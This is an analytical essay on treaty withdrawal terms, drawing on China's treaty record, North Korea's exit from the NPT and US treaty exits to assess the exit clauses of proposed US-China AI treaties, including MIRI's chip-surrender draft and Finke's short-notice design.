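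The United States also had doubts about inspections. Its law implementing the chemical weapons treaty lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty contains no such exception. No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection, which would be the hardest test of the treaty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is still the best evidence that the United States and China will let foreign inspectors into their industries. But its exit terms are mild. A member can leave on 90 days' notice if it decides that its supreme interests are in jeopardy, so the treaty does not show that either country would accept intrusive inspection and costly exit terms together. AI data centres would also be more like nuclear sites than chemical plants, in that both governments would have valuable secrets inside them.

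### What China has left

The People's Republic has rarely left treaties, and there is no well-known case of it quitting a major multilateral treaty in protest. Most of its formal exits appear to be administrative, such as leaving a 1969 convention on liability for oil spills after joining the newer version.

China's alliance with the Soviet Union was the most political case. The 1950 treaty ran for thirty years and would then continue unless one side gave a year's notice. China gave notice in April 1979, and the treaty lapsed on schedule a year later. By then the two countries had been enemies for well over a decade and had fought on their border in 1969.

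China has treated at least one other treaty as finished without leaving it. In the 1984 Joint Declaration, which has no withdrawal clause, it promised Britain that Hong Kong would keep its own system until 2047. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the declaration a historical document that no longer had any practical significance. In 2021 Britain declared China to be in continuing breach, which China denies.

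China's low rate of treaty exit is therefore weak evidence that it feels bound by its treaties. Over Hong Kong and the South China Sea, it gave no notice of withdrawal and instead disputed what its promises meant. It could do the same under an AI treaty.

### Terms in the institutions China founded

China has more influence over how members leave when it helps write the rules. The most detailed example is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in Beijing in January 2016. Under its founding articles, a member can leave at any time on at least six months' written notice, and can cancel that notice before the period ends.

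Leaving ends a member's future duties, but the member still owes its debts and stays liable for its share of loans and guarantees that the bank made before it left. The bank buys back the member's shares but may withhold the money while those loans are outstanding. Every member must agree to any amendment of the articles that changes the right to leave. China has about a quarter of the votes, enough to block most other major changes by itself.

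If the bank and a former member disagree about what is owed, three arbitrators decide. The bank and the country choose one each, and the president of the International Court of Justice appoints the third unless they agree otherwise. China therefore wrote outside adjudication into the exit terms of its own bank. This is contrary evidence, but not very strong, because the founders took much of the text from older development banks, the stakes are financial, and China, as the host and largest shareholder, is unlikely to leave.

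The International Organization for Mediation, in Hong Kong, is closer to what China seems to prefer in disputes between governments. A mediator helps the two sides agree but cannot impose a result. The preamble to the organization's convention, which the Serbian Parliament reproduces, states that joining does not oblige a state to submit any particular dispute.

The IOMed convention took effect on 29 August 2025 with only three ratifications, from China, Nicaragua and Venezuela, according to IOMed's *The Convention on the Establishment of the International Organization for Mediation* (2025). It now has 19 contracting states, and several have narrowed their consent further. In the declarations in IOMed's *Basic Documents*, Venezuela excludes disputes about its vital interests, and Myanmar excludes any matter it considers inappropriate for mediation. China's declaration excludes its WTO disputes,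 so Beijing did not intend mediation to replace the binding rulings it had accepted on trade.

A member has little reason to leave such an organisation, because it can avoid anything it dislikes by withholding its consent.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is the newest international body China has created. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). By November the organization had 38 founding members, and China was the first to ratify the agreement, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

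No government appears to have published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell how a member would leave. The Standing Committee's decision of 6 November, printed in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), approves the agreement in a single sentence and attaches no reservation. When China dislikes a treaty's World Court clause, the committee normally says so in its decision. The lack of such a statement here suggests that the agreement either has no such clause or has one that binds nobody without further consent.

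The organisation's stated work also gives little reason for strict exit terms. 曹 and 孙 report that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described it as practical cooperation and training aimed mainly at developing countries. A state that quit would lose this help, but these accounts give no sign that it would escape a limit on its own AI.

### Three-way nuclear limits

China's refusal to discuss limits on its nuclear weapons fits neither half of the hypothesis. Since 2019, American officials have pressed China to join a three-way agreement with the United States and Russia. China has refused each time, before anyone proposed a court, inspections or a withdrawal clause in any detail.

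China's stated reason for staying out of nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia is that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. The Pentagon estimated that China had just over 600 warheads in 2024 and would have more than 1,000 by 2030, while the United States and Russia each keep around 4,000 in their military stockpiles. In August 2025, after Donald Trump said he wanted talks with both countries, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called including China "neither reasonable nor realistic". When New START expired in February 2026, the ministry repeated that China would not take part at this stage.

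Fu Cong, then the ministry's head of arms control, said more bluntly in July 2020 that China would be happy to join if the United States came down to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen.

Secrecy may be part of the reason, because a limit on warheads is worth little without a way to count them. But China's main objection is to the limit itself. A treaty that froze all three arsenals would leave China permanently behind, and one with equal ceilings would require the other two countries to destroy most of their weapons or let China build up to their level. Meyer would expect a rising state to hold out in this way, since China can hope for a better deal once its arsenal has grown. Even the most lenient withdrawal clause would not remove that reason to wait, and China can already end talks without penalty. In July 2024 it suspended its arms control discussions with Washington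 in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan.

The same difficulty could arise over AI chips. If a treaty froze each country's computing power at its present level, China would be accepting second place, and might refuse to join regardless of the exit terms. Equal limits would meet that objection but require the United States to give up its lead.

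## What leaving has cost: North Korea and the United States

The credibility argument rests on the assumption that a state will stay in a treaty if the consequences of leaving are severe enough. China has almost never quit a major treaty, so its record provides little evidence on this. North Korea and the United States have both quit important treaties and faced very different consequences.

### North Korea's two notices

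North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985 and promised not to build nuclear weapons. To withdraw under the supreme-interests clause in Article X, a member must give three months' notice and its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council, as Kirgis (2003) explains in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*.

In March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It cited an American military exercise with South Korea and the International Atomic Energy Agency's demand to inspect sites that might show whether North Korea had secretly produced plutonium. According to Bunn and Rhinelander's *NPT Withdrawal*, most members of the Security Council were ready to insist that North Korea stay in the treaty, but China objected, and the Council only called on it to admit the inspectors. North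 Korea then held talks with the United States and suspended its notice one day before it would have taken effect.

In 1994, as the United States prepared for a possible attack on North Korea's reactor, former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, and the two governments reached a deal. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. Its threat to leave probably helped it get these terms.

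The deal collapsed after American officials said in 2002 that North Korea had admitted to enriching uranium for weapons. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. It argued that it had served all but one day of its notice period in 1993 and had only that day left to serve. It accused the United States of planning a pre-emptive nuclear attack, and a ruling-party commentary quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy referred to avoiding "the miserable fate of Iraq". North Korea also said it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons (PBS NewsHour, *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty*, 2003).

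### Was the exit valid?

A state probably can't suspend a withdrawal notice for ten years and then count only the last day that remained. If it can't, North Korea's three months ran until 10 April 2003. Kirgis thought that giving too little notice might not invalidate the withdrawal, because Article X words the notice period as a promise rather than a condition. In theory, a state harmed by the short notice could claim compensation. The treaty has no procedure for deciding whether a member gave its reasons in good faith.

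The members of the NPT have never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal is valid. At some of their meetings, the chair took custody of North Korea's nameplate. Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea's UN representative, Kim Song, calls Western demands that his country fulfil the treaty a violation of international law, according to Newswav's *North Korea says it is not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty*.

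The dispute had little practical effect. North Korea expelled the inspectors around the time it left, and little happened on 10 April. China again opposed action by the Security Council and hosted negotiations instead.

### The price came later

North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, 45 months after its exit. Within five days, the Council unanimously imposed sanctions. The United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2006) lists bans on selling North Korea heavy weapons, nuclear technology and luxury goods, and an asset freeze and travel ban on people connected with the nuclear programme. China voted in favour but said it did not approve of inspecting North Korean cargo. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1718 (2006)* (2006) also demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal from the NPT.

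The Security Council punished North Korea for testing a bomb, and might have done nothing if it had left the treaty without testing one. When North Korea decided to leave, it could not have known how severe the sanctions would be, and it had reason to hope there would be none because China opposed them.

The sanctions eventually became very severe. Resolutions in 2016 and 2017 banned most of North Korea's main exports, and its recorded exports fell by more than four fifths in 2018. But it kept building nuclear weapons. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that it has about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more. South Korea's defence minister put the number at 80 to 120 in August, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026). A new enrichment plant, described in The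 Cipher Brief's *That Other Nuclear Nightmare*, would let it build more.

North Korea's isolation has also eased. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. Kim Jong-un, North Korea's leader, met Xi Jinping on a state visit to Beijing this week, and Donald Trump hinted afterwards that he would meet Kim too, according to The Korea Times' *Trump again hints at possibility of meeting N. Korean leader* (2026).

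Severe penalties therefore did not keep North Korea in the NPT or bring it back. Its government seems to have believed that its survival depended on nuclear weapons, and ordinary North Koreans suffered much of the harm from the penalties. If a government came to believe that its survival depended on superintelligence, sanctions might do just as little to deter it.

The case does not show that the consequences of leaving a treaty never deter states. Bunn and Rhinelander feared in 2005 that other states would follow North Korea out, but none did in the next two decades. What happened to North Korea may have deterred some, though most did not want to build a bomb anyway.

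After North Korea left the NPT, some governments proposed stricter terms for leaving. In 2004, France proposed that the Security Council could bar a departing state from using nuclear materials and equipment it had acquired from others as a member, and that the state should return them. Germany wanted to deny the right to leave to any state that was violating the treaty. These ideas resemble the surrender terms in the Scher draft on superintelligence, but the NPT's members never made them binding.

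Bunn and Rhinelander supported such measures but were unsure what North Korea would have had to give up. The Soviet Union had begun helping North Korea in the 1950s, long before it joined the treaty. North Korea's plutonium came from a reactor it had copied from a published British design, and the uranium was probably its own. Requiring a country to return what it had received would do little if it could make what it needed.

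### Four agreements the United States left

None of the four agreements below set a penalty for leaving. The Iran deal of 2015 was a political commitment rather than a treaty and had no withdrawal clause.

| Agreement | Exit terms | Notice or announcement | Exit took effect | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Supreme interests, six months' notice | December 2001 | June 2002 | The need for defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states |
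| Iran nuclear deal | None | May 2018 | At once | The deal was too weak, and key limits would expire |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Supreme interests, six months' notice | February 2019 | August 2019 | Russian violations |
| Paris Agreement, first exit | Three-year wait, one year's notice | November 2019 | November 2020 | Cost to the economy |
| Paris Agreement, second exit | The same | January 2025 | January 2026 | Much the same |

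Leaving the ABM Treaty did the United States little harm at first. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, and in May 2002, before the exit took effect, he signed a new treaty with George W. Bush to reduce deployed warheads. In June, the day after the American exit, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.

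The exit may have done more harm to the United States later, under Bush's successors. In 2018 Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons, including the Sarmat missile and the nuclear-powered Burevestnik, and said that Russia had developed them in response to the American exit. SIPRI reports that another test of Sarmat failed in 2025 and that Russia claimed a successful long flight for Burevestnik. Russia might have built some of these weapons anyway, so it is hard to say how much the exit contributed.

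The Iran deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Iran kept to the main limits for about a year after Trump left the deal and restored American sanctions. It then exceeded them in stages, and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. The United States has since gone to war with Iran, and The Cipher Brief describes the future of the country's enrichment plants and uranium as unfinished business. The war had other causes too, and critics would say the deal only postponed the problem.

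By leaving the Iran nuclear deal, the United States also lost a way to restore UN sanctions on Iran. The deal let a participant restore the old sanctions if Iran broke its promises, and no other country could veto this. When the Trump administration tried to use the procedure in 2020, thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members objected because the United States had left the deal. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in, used it successfully in 2025.

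The INF exit did the least diplomatic damage. NATO members agreed that Russia had violated the treaty by deploying a banned missile, and they blamed Russia for the treaty's end. Leaving seems to do less diplomatic damage when a country has a good excuse. The exit also let Washington deploy medium-range missiles in Asia to counter China, which the treaty had never limited. But it freed Russia to deploy such missiles openly. Russia has used its new Oreshnik missile against Ukraine, without nuclear warheads, and is building a base for it in Belarus, according to SIPRI.

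The United States did not always keep complying during the notice periods. It suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty the day it gave notice, citing Russia's breach. In June 2017, Trump announced that the country would immediately stop carrying out its Paris Agreement commitments, more than three years before it could legally leave. A long notice period in an AI treaty would give China time to prepare only if the United States kept to the treaty's limits during that period.

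### How Paris kept the first exit to 107 days

Trump's government gave notice on 4 November 2019, the day the Paris Agreement's three-year wait ended. The exit took effect a year later, only eleven weeks before Joe Biden became president. Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and membership resumed thirty days later, on 19 February 2021 (UN News, *Secretary-General welcomes US return to Paris Agreement on Climate Change*). The United States had been out for 107 days, by the count in The Week's *The U.S. has officially rejoined the Paris climate accord*.

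If the Paris Agreement had required only a year's notice and no waiting period, Trump could have withdrawn the United States by June 2018, and it would have been out for about 32 months. The actual delay also made it easier for Biden to reverse the decision, because other governments had hardly had time to adjust to an agreement without the United States.

The same terms delayed the second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement much less. Rejoining restarted the three-year wait, but it ended in February 2024, before Trump returned to office. He gave notice on 27 January 2025, according to the United Nations' official notice to other members, *United States of America* (2025), and the country was out a year later. It is the only country to have left the agreement twice (Schonhardt, *So long, Paris*, 2026). A waiting period in an AI treaty would similarly prevent withdrawal for the first few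 years, after which only the notice period would delay it. A one-year notice period would outlast a president only if the president gave notice in the last year of a term.

### More exits in 2026

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The list includes the UN climate convention of 1992, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) dates the notice of withdrawal from the convention to 27 February 2026, so the United States remains a member until 27 February 2027.

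Leaving the convention could slow the next return to the Paris Agreement, because only members of the convention can join the agreement. A future president would have to rejoin both, and lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 consent would still be enough to rejoin the convention.

The exits continued in September, when the United States left a European anti-corruption group that only Russia and Belarus had quit before (Associated Press, *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel*, 2026). The group responded mildly, saying it remained open to working with the United States again.

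It is too early to say what these departures will cost. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, argues in *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (UN Climate Change, 2026) that leaving the convention will damage American jobs and living standards, but his job is to defend the treaty. *Retreating from Internationalism* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) points out that the administration had already disengaged from some of the bodies on the list, which makes the practical effect of leaving them hard to measure. Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow*, finds that global public support for cooperation largely survives announcements of American withdrawal, and considers a wave of withdrawals unlikely.

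### What former partners do

Averell Schmidt's study in the American Journal of Political Science is the best attempt to measure the damage across many treaties. Schmidt collected data on ratifications of and withdrawals from 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the UN between 1945 and 2010. In 572 cases, a state left a treaty while others remained bound. The study uses only the 222 in which that state was the first to leave, because one exit can encourage others.

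For each exit, Schmidt counted how often other states ratified treaties that the departing state already belonged to. Schmidt then compared members of the treaty the state had left with similar non-members. If ratifications fell only among the members, the exit was the likely cause.

Members ratified 7.9% fewer such treaties over the seven years after an exit, compared with non-members. In a typical case, 25 members together ratified 339 treaties instead of 368, a loss of a little over one per member. The members' cooperation did not fall before the exit, which counts against the idea that relations were already getting worse. Non-members did not change their behaviour.

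Schmidt concludes that states react more to broken promises made to them than to general news that a country is unreliable. If that is right, a government could leave many treaties without worrying countries that did not belong to them. But China was a party to both the Paris Agreement and the Iran deal when the United States left them.

The reaction to a withdrawal can be emotional. In 1966, when Charles de Gaulle told US Secretary of State Dean Rusk that American troops had to leave France, Rusk asked whether that included the dead Americans in military cemeteries there. President Lyndon Johnson had forbidden reprisals, but American and West German officials still tried to punish France in the negotiations that followed. French cooperation with NATO members had recovered by 1972.

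The effect was larger when a major power left, and exits from security and economic treaties also harmed cooperation in other fields. Even so, an average loss of about 8% would not deter a government that expected a decisive lead in AI. The study is weak evidence on arms control, because only nine of its exits were from security treaties. It excludes bilateral treaties and stops in 2010, so it covers none of the American exits described here.

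### What an American promise is worth to Beijing

American treaty exits now tend to follow elections. In polls cited by the Fletcher Forum's *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments*, 73% of Republicans supported leaving the INF Treaty and 74% of Democrats opposed it. The split over the Paris Agreement was similar. A Chinese official would have to assume that if a president from one party signed an AI treaty, the next president from the other party might leave it.

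During talks in 2021 and 2022 on reviving the nuclear deal, Iran demanded a guarantee that no later U.S. president would leave it again. The Biden administration said it could not bind its successors. Iran also reportedly wanted to store its advanced centrifuges instead of destroying them, so that it could restart quickly if the Americans left. The talks failed, partly because of this dispute. In an AI treaty, China might for the same reason insist on storing chips that the United States wanted it to destroy.

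Countries sometimes sign a new treaty with a partner that left an earlier one. Russia signed New START in 2010, eight years after the United States left the ABM Treaty. But the new treaty had strict inspections, so Russia did not have to rely on trust alone.

An easy exit might therefore help an AI treaty through the Senate while making it worth less to Beijing. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of desertion lowered the treaty's value to the state by 12. If China thought there was a 40% chance that the United States would desert, its value to China would fall by 24, and the treaty would not be worth joining even if China were certain that it would never want to leave.

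China also could not count on the UN to penalize an American exit, because the United States could veto any Security Council sanctions against itself. The penalties would have to come from the treaty's other members, the largest of which would be China.

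## Draft AI treaties and the positions of Washington and Beijing

Two of the AI treaty designs researchers have published set nearly opposite terms for leaving. In November 2025 four members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants to stop superintelligence, released *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under its Article XV, a state that left would have to give up most of its AI hardware. In June 2026 Finke proposed a five-year agreement that would let a state leave on four months' notice and keep everything it owned. The American and Chinese governments have begun talking to each other about AI, but neither has offered to accept any binding limits.

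| | Scher draft | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Ground for leaving | Supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
| Notice period | Twelve months | Four months |
| Hardware the leaving state gives up | Large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | None |
| Risks after leaving | Sanctions, sabotage or force if it pursues superintelligence | None specified |

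### What a departing state would hand over

Like an ordinary arms control clause, Article XV sets no end date and lets a member leave if it decides that its supreme interests are in jeopardy. Unusually, the member must give up hardware during its twelve months' notice.

The surrender terms cover any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and big AI companies own tens of thousands of them. A departing state would therefore lose nearly all the hardware that runs its existing chatbots and coding tools, as well as the means to train new ones. Members keep that hardware in monitored data centres and may keep running the AI they already have.

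The terms also cover equipment for making advanced chips, which the draft defines as chips from the 28-nanometre generation, introduced in about 2011, onward. Read literally, the terms cover much of the machinery that makes ordinary chips for phones, computers and cars. Scher and colleagues may not have intended this, since they leave several definitions for a later annex.

They propose such heavy terms mainly because they think superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so a state cannot be free to build it just because it has left a treaty. They also fear that one departure could set off others. And they see the surrender as a way to avoid war, because the other members would have less reason to attack a country that plainly had no means to build the forbidden systems.

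They admit that these terms exceed precedent but describe their approach as minimal, and they list harsher options. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres. Chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Members could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the treaty.

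Unlike Article XV, these devices would still work if a departing government refused to hand over its chips. But a kill switch would give a rival control over a large part of a country's economy from the day that country joined. Governments would probably find that harder to accept than a promise to surrender chips later.

### Seats and vetoes

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. MIRI's *Summary* adds that they might remain its only members. The council would act by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body that would coordinate monitoring. Amendments would also need every member's consent.

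In an earlier version of the draft, which appears as Article XV in *If Anyone Builds It*, a single international agency oversees a withdrawing country's surrender of its chips. The November 2025 version adds the council members as overseers, so Chinese officials could help supervise the dismantling of American data centres if the United States withdrew, and vice versa.

The draft's veto would protect the United States less than it seems to, although the Senate's approval of the UN Charter in 1945 suggests that a veto is the right thing to offer Washington. The council needs a consensus to approve a short-notice inspection, and apparently also to find that a member has broken the rules. The draft makes no exception for the member under suspicion, so the United States could block an order to give up its chips. But it could not block an attack on its data centres, because the council would review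 an attack only afterwards. Joining would therefore mean agreeing in advance that another country may sabotage its property, which permanent members of the UN Security Council have never had to do.

The two powers would also control much of each other's research. The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, used about three times that. Runs above 10^22 operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, so a Chinese official could stop an American company from training a fairly small model. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately tighten some limits for thirty days before the council had to approve the change. Senators who worried about Article 10 of the League Covenant would probably have objected to these clauses before they objected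 to the exit terms.

Together, vetoes and harsh exit terms also give a dissatisfied member a reason to stay and obstruct the treaty. By staying, it could keep the chips it would owe the others if it left, veto inspections of suspected secret sites and dispute the technical body's findings, much as the United States stayed in the WTO while blocking its appeals process. Permanent inspectors at declared data centres and the threat of force would make such obstruction harder.

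### Where four months comes from

Finke worries about a different scenario. China and the NATO countries have agreed to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI. A country outside the agreement, far behind the members, then acquires enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts to build a data centre for them. Finke wants the members to be able to withdraw in time to stay ahead.

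The notice period therefore depends on how fast anyone can build. The quickest plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre, the largest kind, allows 12 months, but one company finished a frontier data centre in around four. Finke uses the shorter time. A notice period of around four months is fairly short by historical standards, though longer than those in about 28% of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied.

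A four-month notice period leaves no time for late discovery. Suppose an outsider starts building on 1 January and finishes on 1 May. A member that finds out on 1 March and gives notice the same day stays bound until 1 July, two months after the outsider is ready. A country with a seven-month lead could tolerate that delay. Four months will be too long if construction gets faster, but members could accept a longer notice period if they learn to track chips outside their own borders.

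On the same dates, twelve months' notice would bind the member until the following March. That would be far too late to defend against an outsider, but under the Scher draft members would try to stop the outsider, by force if necessary, rather than leave the treaty.

Finke would drop the right to leave if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. The evidence for this is thin. Finke cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over departures from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the naval treaty let members leave on two years' notice after a minimum term of about 14 years, and Japan did.

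A ban on leaving would last only five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the members could not agree on them by the end, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it expire. Every member could therefore leave in year five without claiming an emergency. Finke recognises a drawback: companies expecting the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to race, so the final year might resemble a notice period for all members at once.

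### The convention that already exists

McBride and Thierer (2025) note in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that the Biden administration signed an AI treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention is easy to leave, since a member can give notice at any time, without a reason, and is out a little over three months later.

The convention also imposes few obligations. It requires members to adopt "appropriate" measures to protect rights and democracy, sets no limit on how powerful an AI may be, and does not require them to apply it to activities that protect their national security. The United States has signed but not ratified it, so it is not bound by even these terms, and China took no part in the negotiations. The convention therefore fits the view that states readily sign shallow treaties, but it can't show whether easy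 exit helped persuade the United States to sign, because the United States would have had little reason to leave.

### Would either power sign a strict treaty?

McBride and Thierer argue that it would be "foolish for the United States to tie its own hands" with any binding limit on AI. In their view, other countries would use the time to catch up with or overtake it, and governments cheat on their promises when their security is at stake. Checking compliance would require access to models, data and code that no government or company would grant to a competitor.

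These opponents object to the limits themselves, so a gentler withdrawal clause would not win them over. Their claim that rivals cheat could equally support harsher penalties, if anyone could apply them, but they doubt that any penalty would bind an authoritarian state.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has drawbacks, including the loss of the American technological lead and the risk that inspections would leak secrets. They also accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to stop AI development. In the version published in a conference's proceedings in July 2026, they repeat that the political will does not yet exist.

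They give three replies:

- Leaders who understood the danger would act, because even a 10% chance of human extinction is far higher than governments accept from, say, nuclear power stations.
- The agreement does not depend on trust. Each power would run its own verification effort, using its intelligence services, and would receive everything the technical body learned.
- The two countries could get there in stages, starting with joint declarations and hotlines.

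MIRI adds that many policies had no political support until a crisis, a near miss or a change in public opinion suddenly created it. This is true and is a reason to have a draft ready, but it doesn't show that this draft will ever find support. The first reply matters most because the other two hardly help if it is wrong. A government that sees no great danger has no reason to accept the inspections or the later stages.

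The draft tries to bring in holdouts by offering members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and allowing sanctions against reluctant states. This might work on a middle-sized country that wants chips, but it would not work on the United States or China, because the coalition that is supposed to apply the pressure would not exist without them.

### What the two governments have said

In February 2025 the United States refused to sign the nonbinding closing statement of an AI summit in Paris. China and dozens of other countries signed it. Britain also refused, though it is now campaigning for an AI agreement. That November the United States stayed away from the G20 summit in Johannesburg and declined to join a declaration with a section on AI governance. Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* attributes that partly to American complaints about the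 host country.

Donald Trump's position has since hardened. On 22 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* quotes his promise to encourage the technology, "not rein it in". He likened warnings about AI to warnings about climate change. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

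Not everybody in Washington agrees. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. ("SI", short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Trump conceded in November that the technology had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful".

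China speaks much more warmly about international governance than the United States does. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for equal rights to develop AI and opposes "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back, according to South China Morning Post's *AI deal shows China, US can cooperate on tech rules despite rivalry*. In July 2026, when China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, Xi Jinping said no single country should dominate AI.

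None of this would limit China's own most powerful systems. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that when American technology leaders called for slower development, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fear-mongering". When the leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures for advanced AI that September, neither the United States nor China signed, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. So Beijing wants a larger part in writing the world's AI rules and Washington mostly doesn't want such rules, but for now both avoid rules that would bind them.

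### The talks of 2024 to 2026

The two governments have still agreed on some things. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had said so, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for about 12 hours in September 2026, two days before Trump's UN speech. Bessent said the next step was to agree on how to handle critical threats, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. American export controls on chips were not on the agenda for the AI talks. At their summit in Washington later that week, Trump and Xi approved a regular dialogue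 on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the White House had not explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

The dialogue had begun by 11 November. Bessent expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced their agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese account, in which Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control.

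The military pledge is very loose. VOA reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had again restricted China's access to advanced chips.

Britain hopes for something firmer. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to check them, and AI must serve good purposes and stay out of the wrong hands. Burnham wants leaders to sign in November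 2027. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, says that few people know what form the compact will take and that it will need American and Chinese approval.

None of the officials quoted in these reports mentioned terms for leaving. Such terms would have little use yet, because a government can stop answering a hotline or drop a spoken pledge without giving notice. If the Manchester Compact turns out to be a political declaration, it will not need a withdrawal clause either. The talks resemble the early stages of MIRI's path, which begins with joint pledges and secure channels. The next steps would be harder, because each country would have to tell the other about its most powerful systems, its data centres and its large training runs in advance. Exit terms would become relevant only after that, when the two sides began to negotiate limits.

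### Who would lose more by leaving

The rest of this comparison is inference, because neither government has commented on either design.

Under the Scher draft, the United States would have far more chips to surrender than China. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2025 that about three quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it knew of was in the United States and about 15% was in China. On those figures, the United States would lose five times as many chips as China by leaving. The estimate is old and covered only part of the world's clusters, but the gap is probably still wide. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in making chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He had an interest in saying so because he was defending American chip controls at the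 time.

China's loss would be smaller but might be harder to repair. Most AI chips are made in Taiwan with machines from a single Dutch company. If the United States left the treaty, it could press those suppliers to sell to it anyway, and it might succeed because it is an old ally and customer. China already faces restrictions on what it can buy and is building its own chip industry in response, but Article XV would take that industry away too.

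Finke's design reverses the effect of the American advantage. Since no country surrenders anything, the one with more chips is better prepared after an exit. If both countries left on the same day, the United States could resume with about five times China's computing power. The option to leave easily is therefore worth more to Washington, and Beijing is in more danger if the other side uses it.

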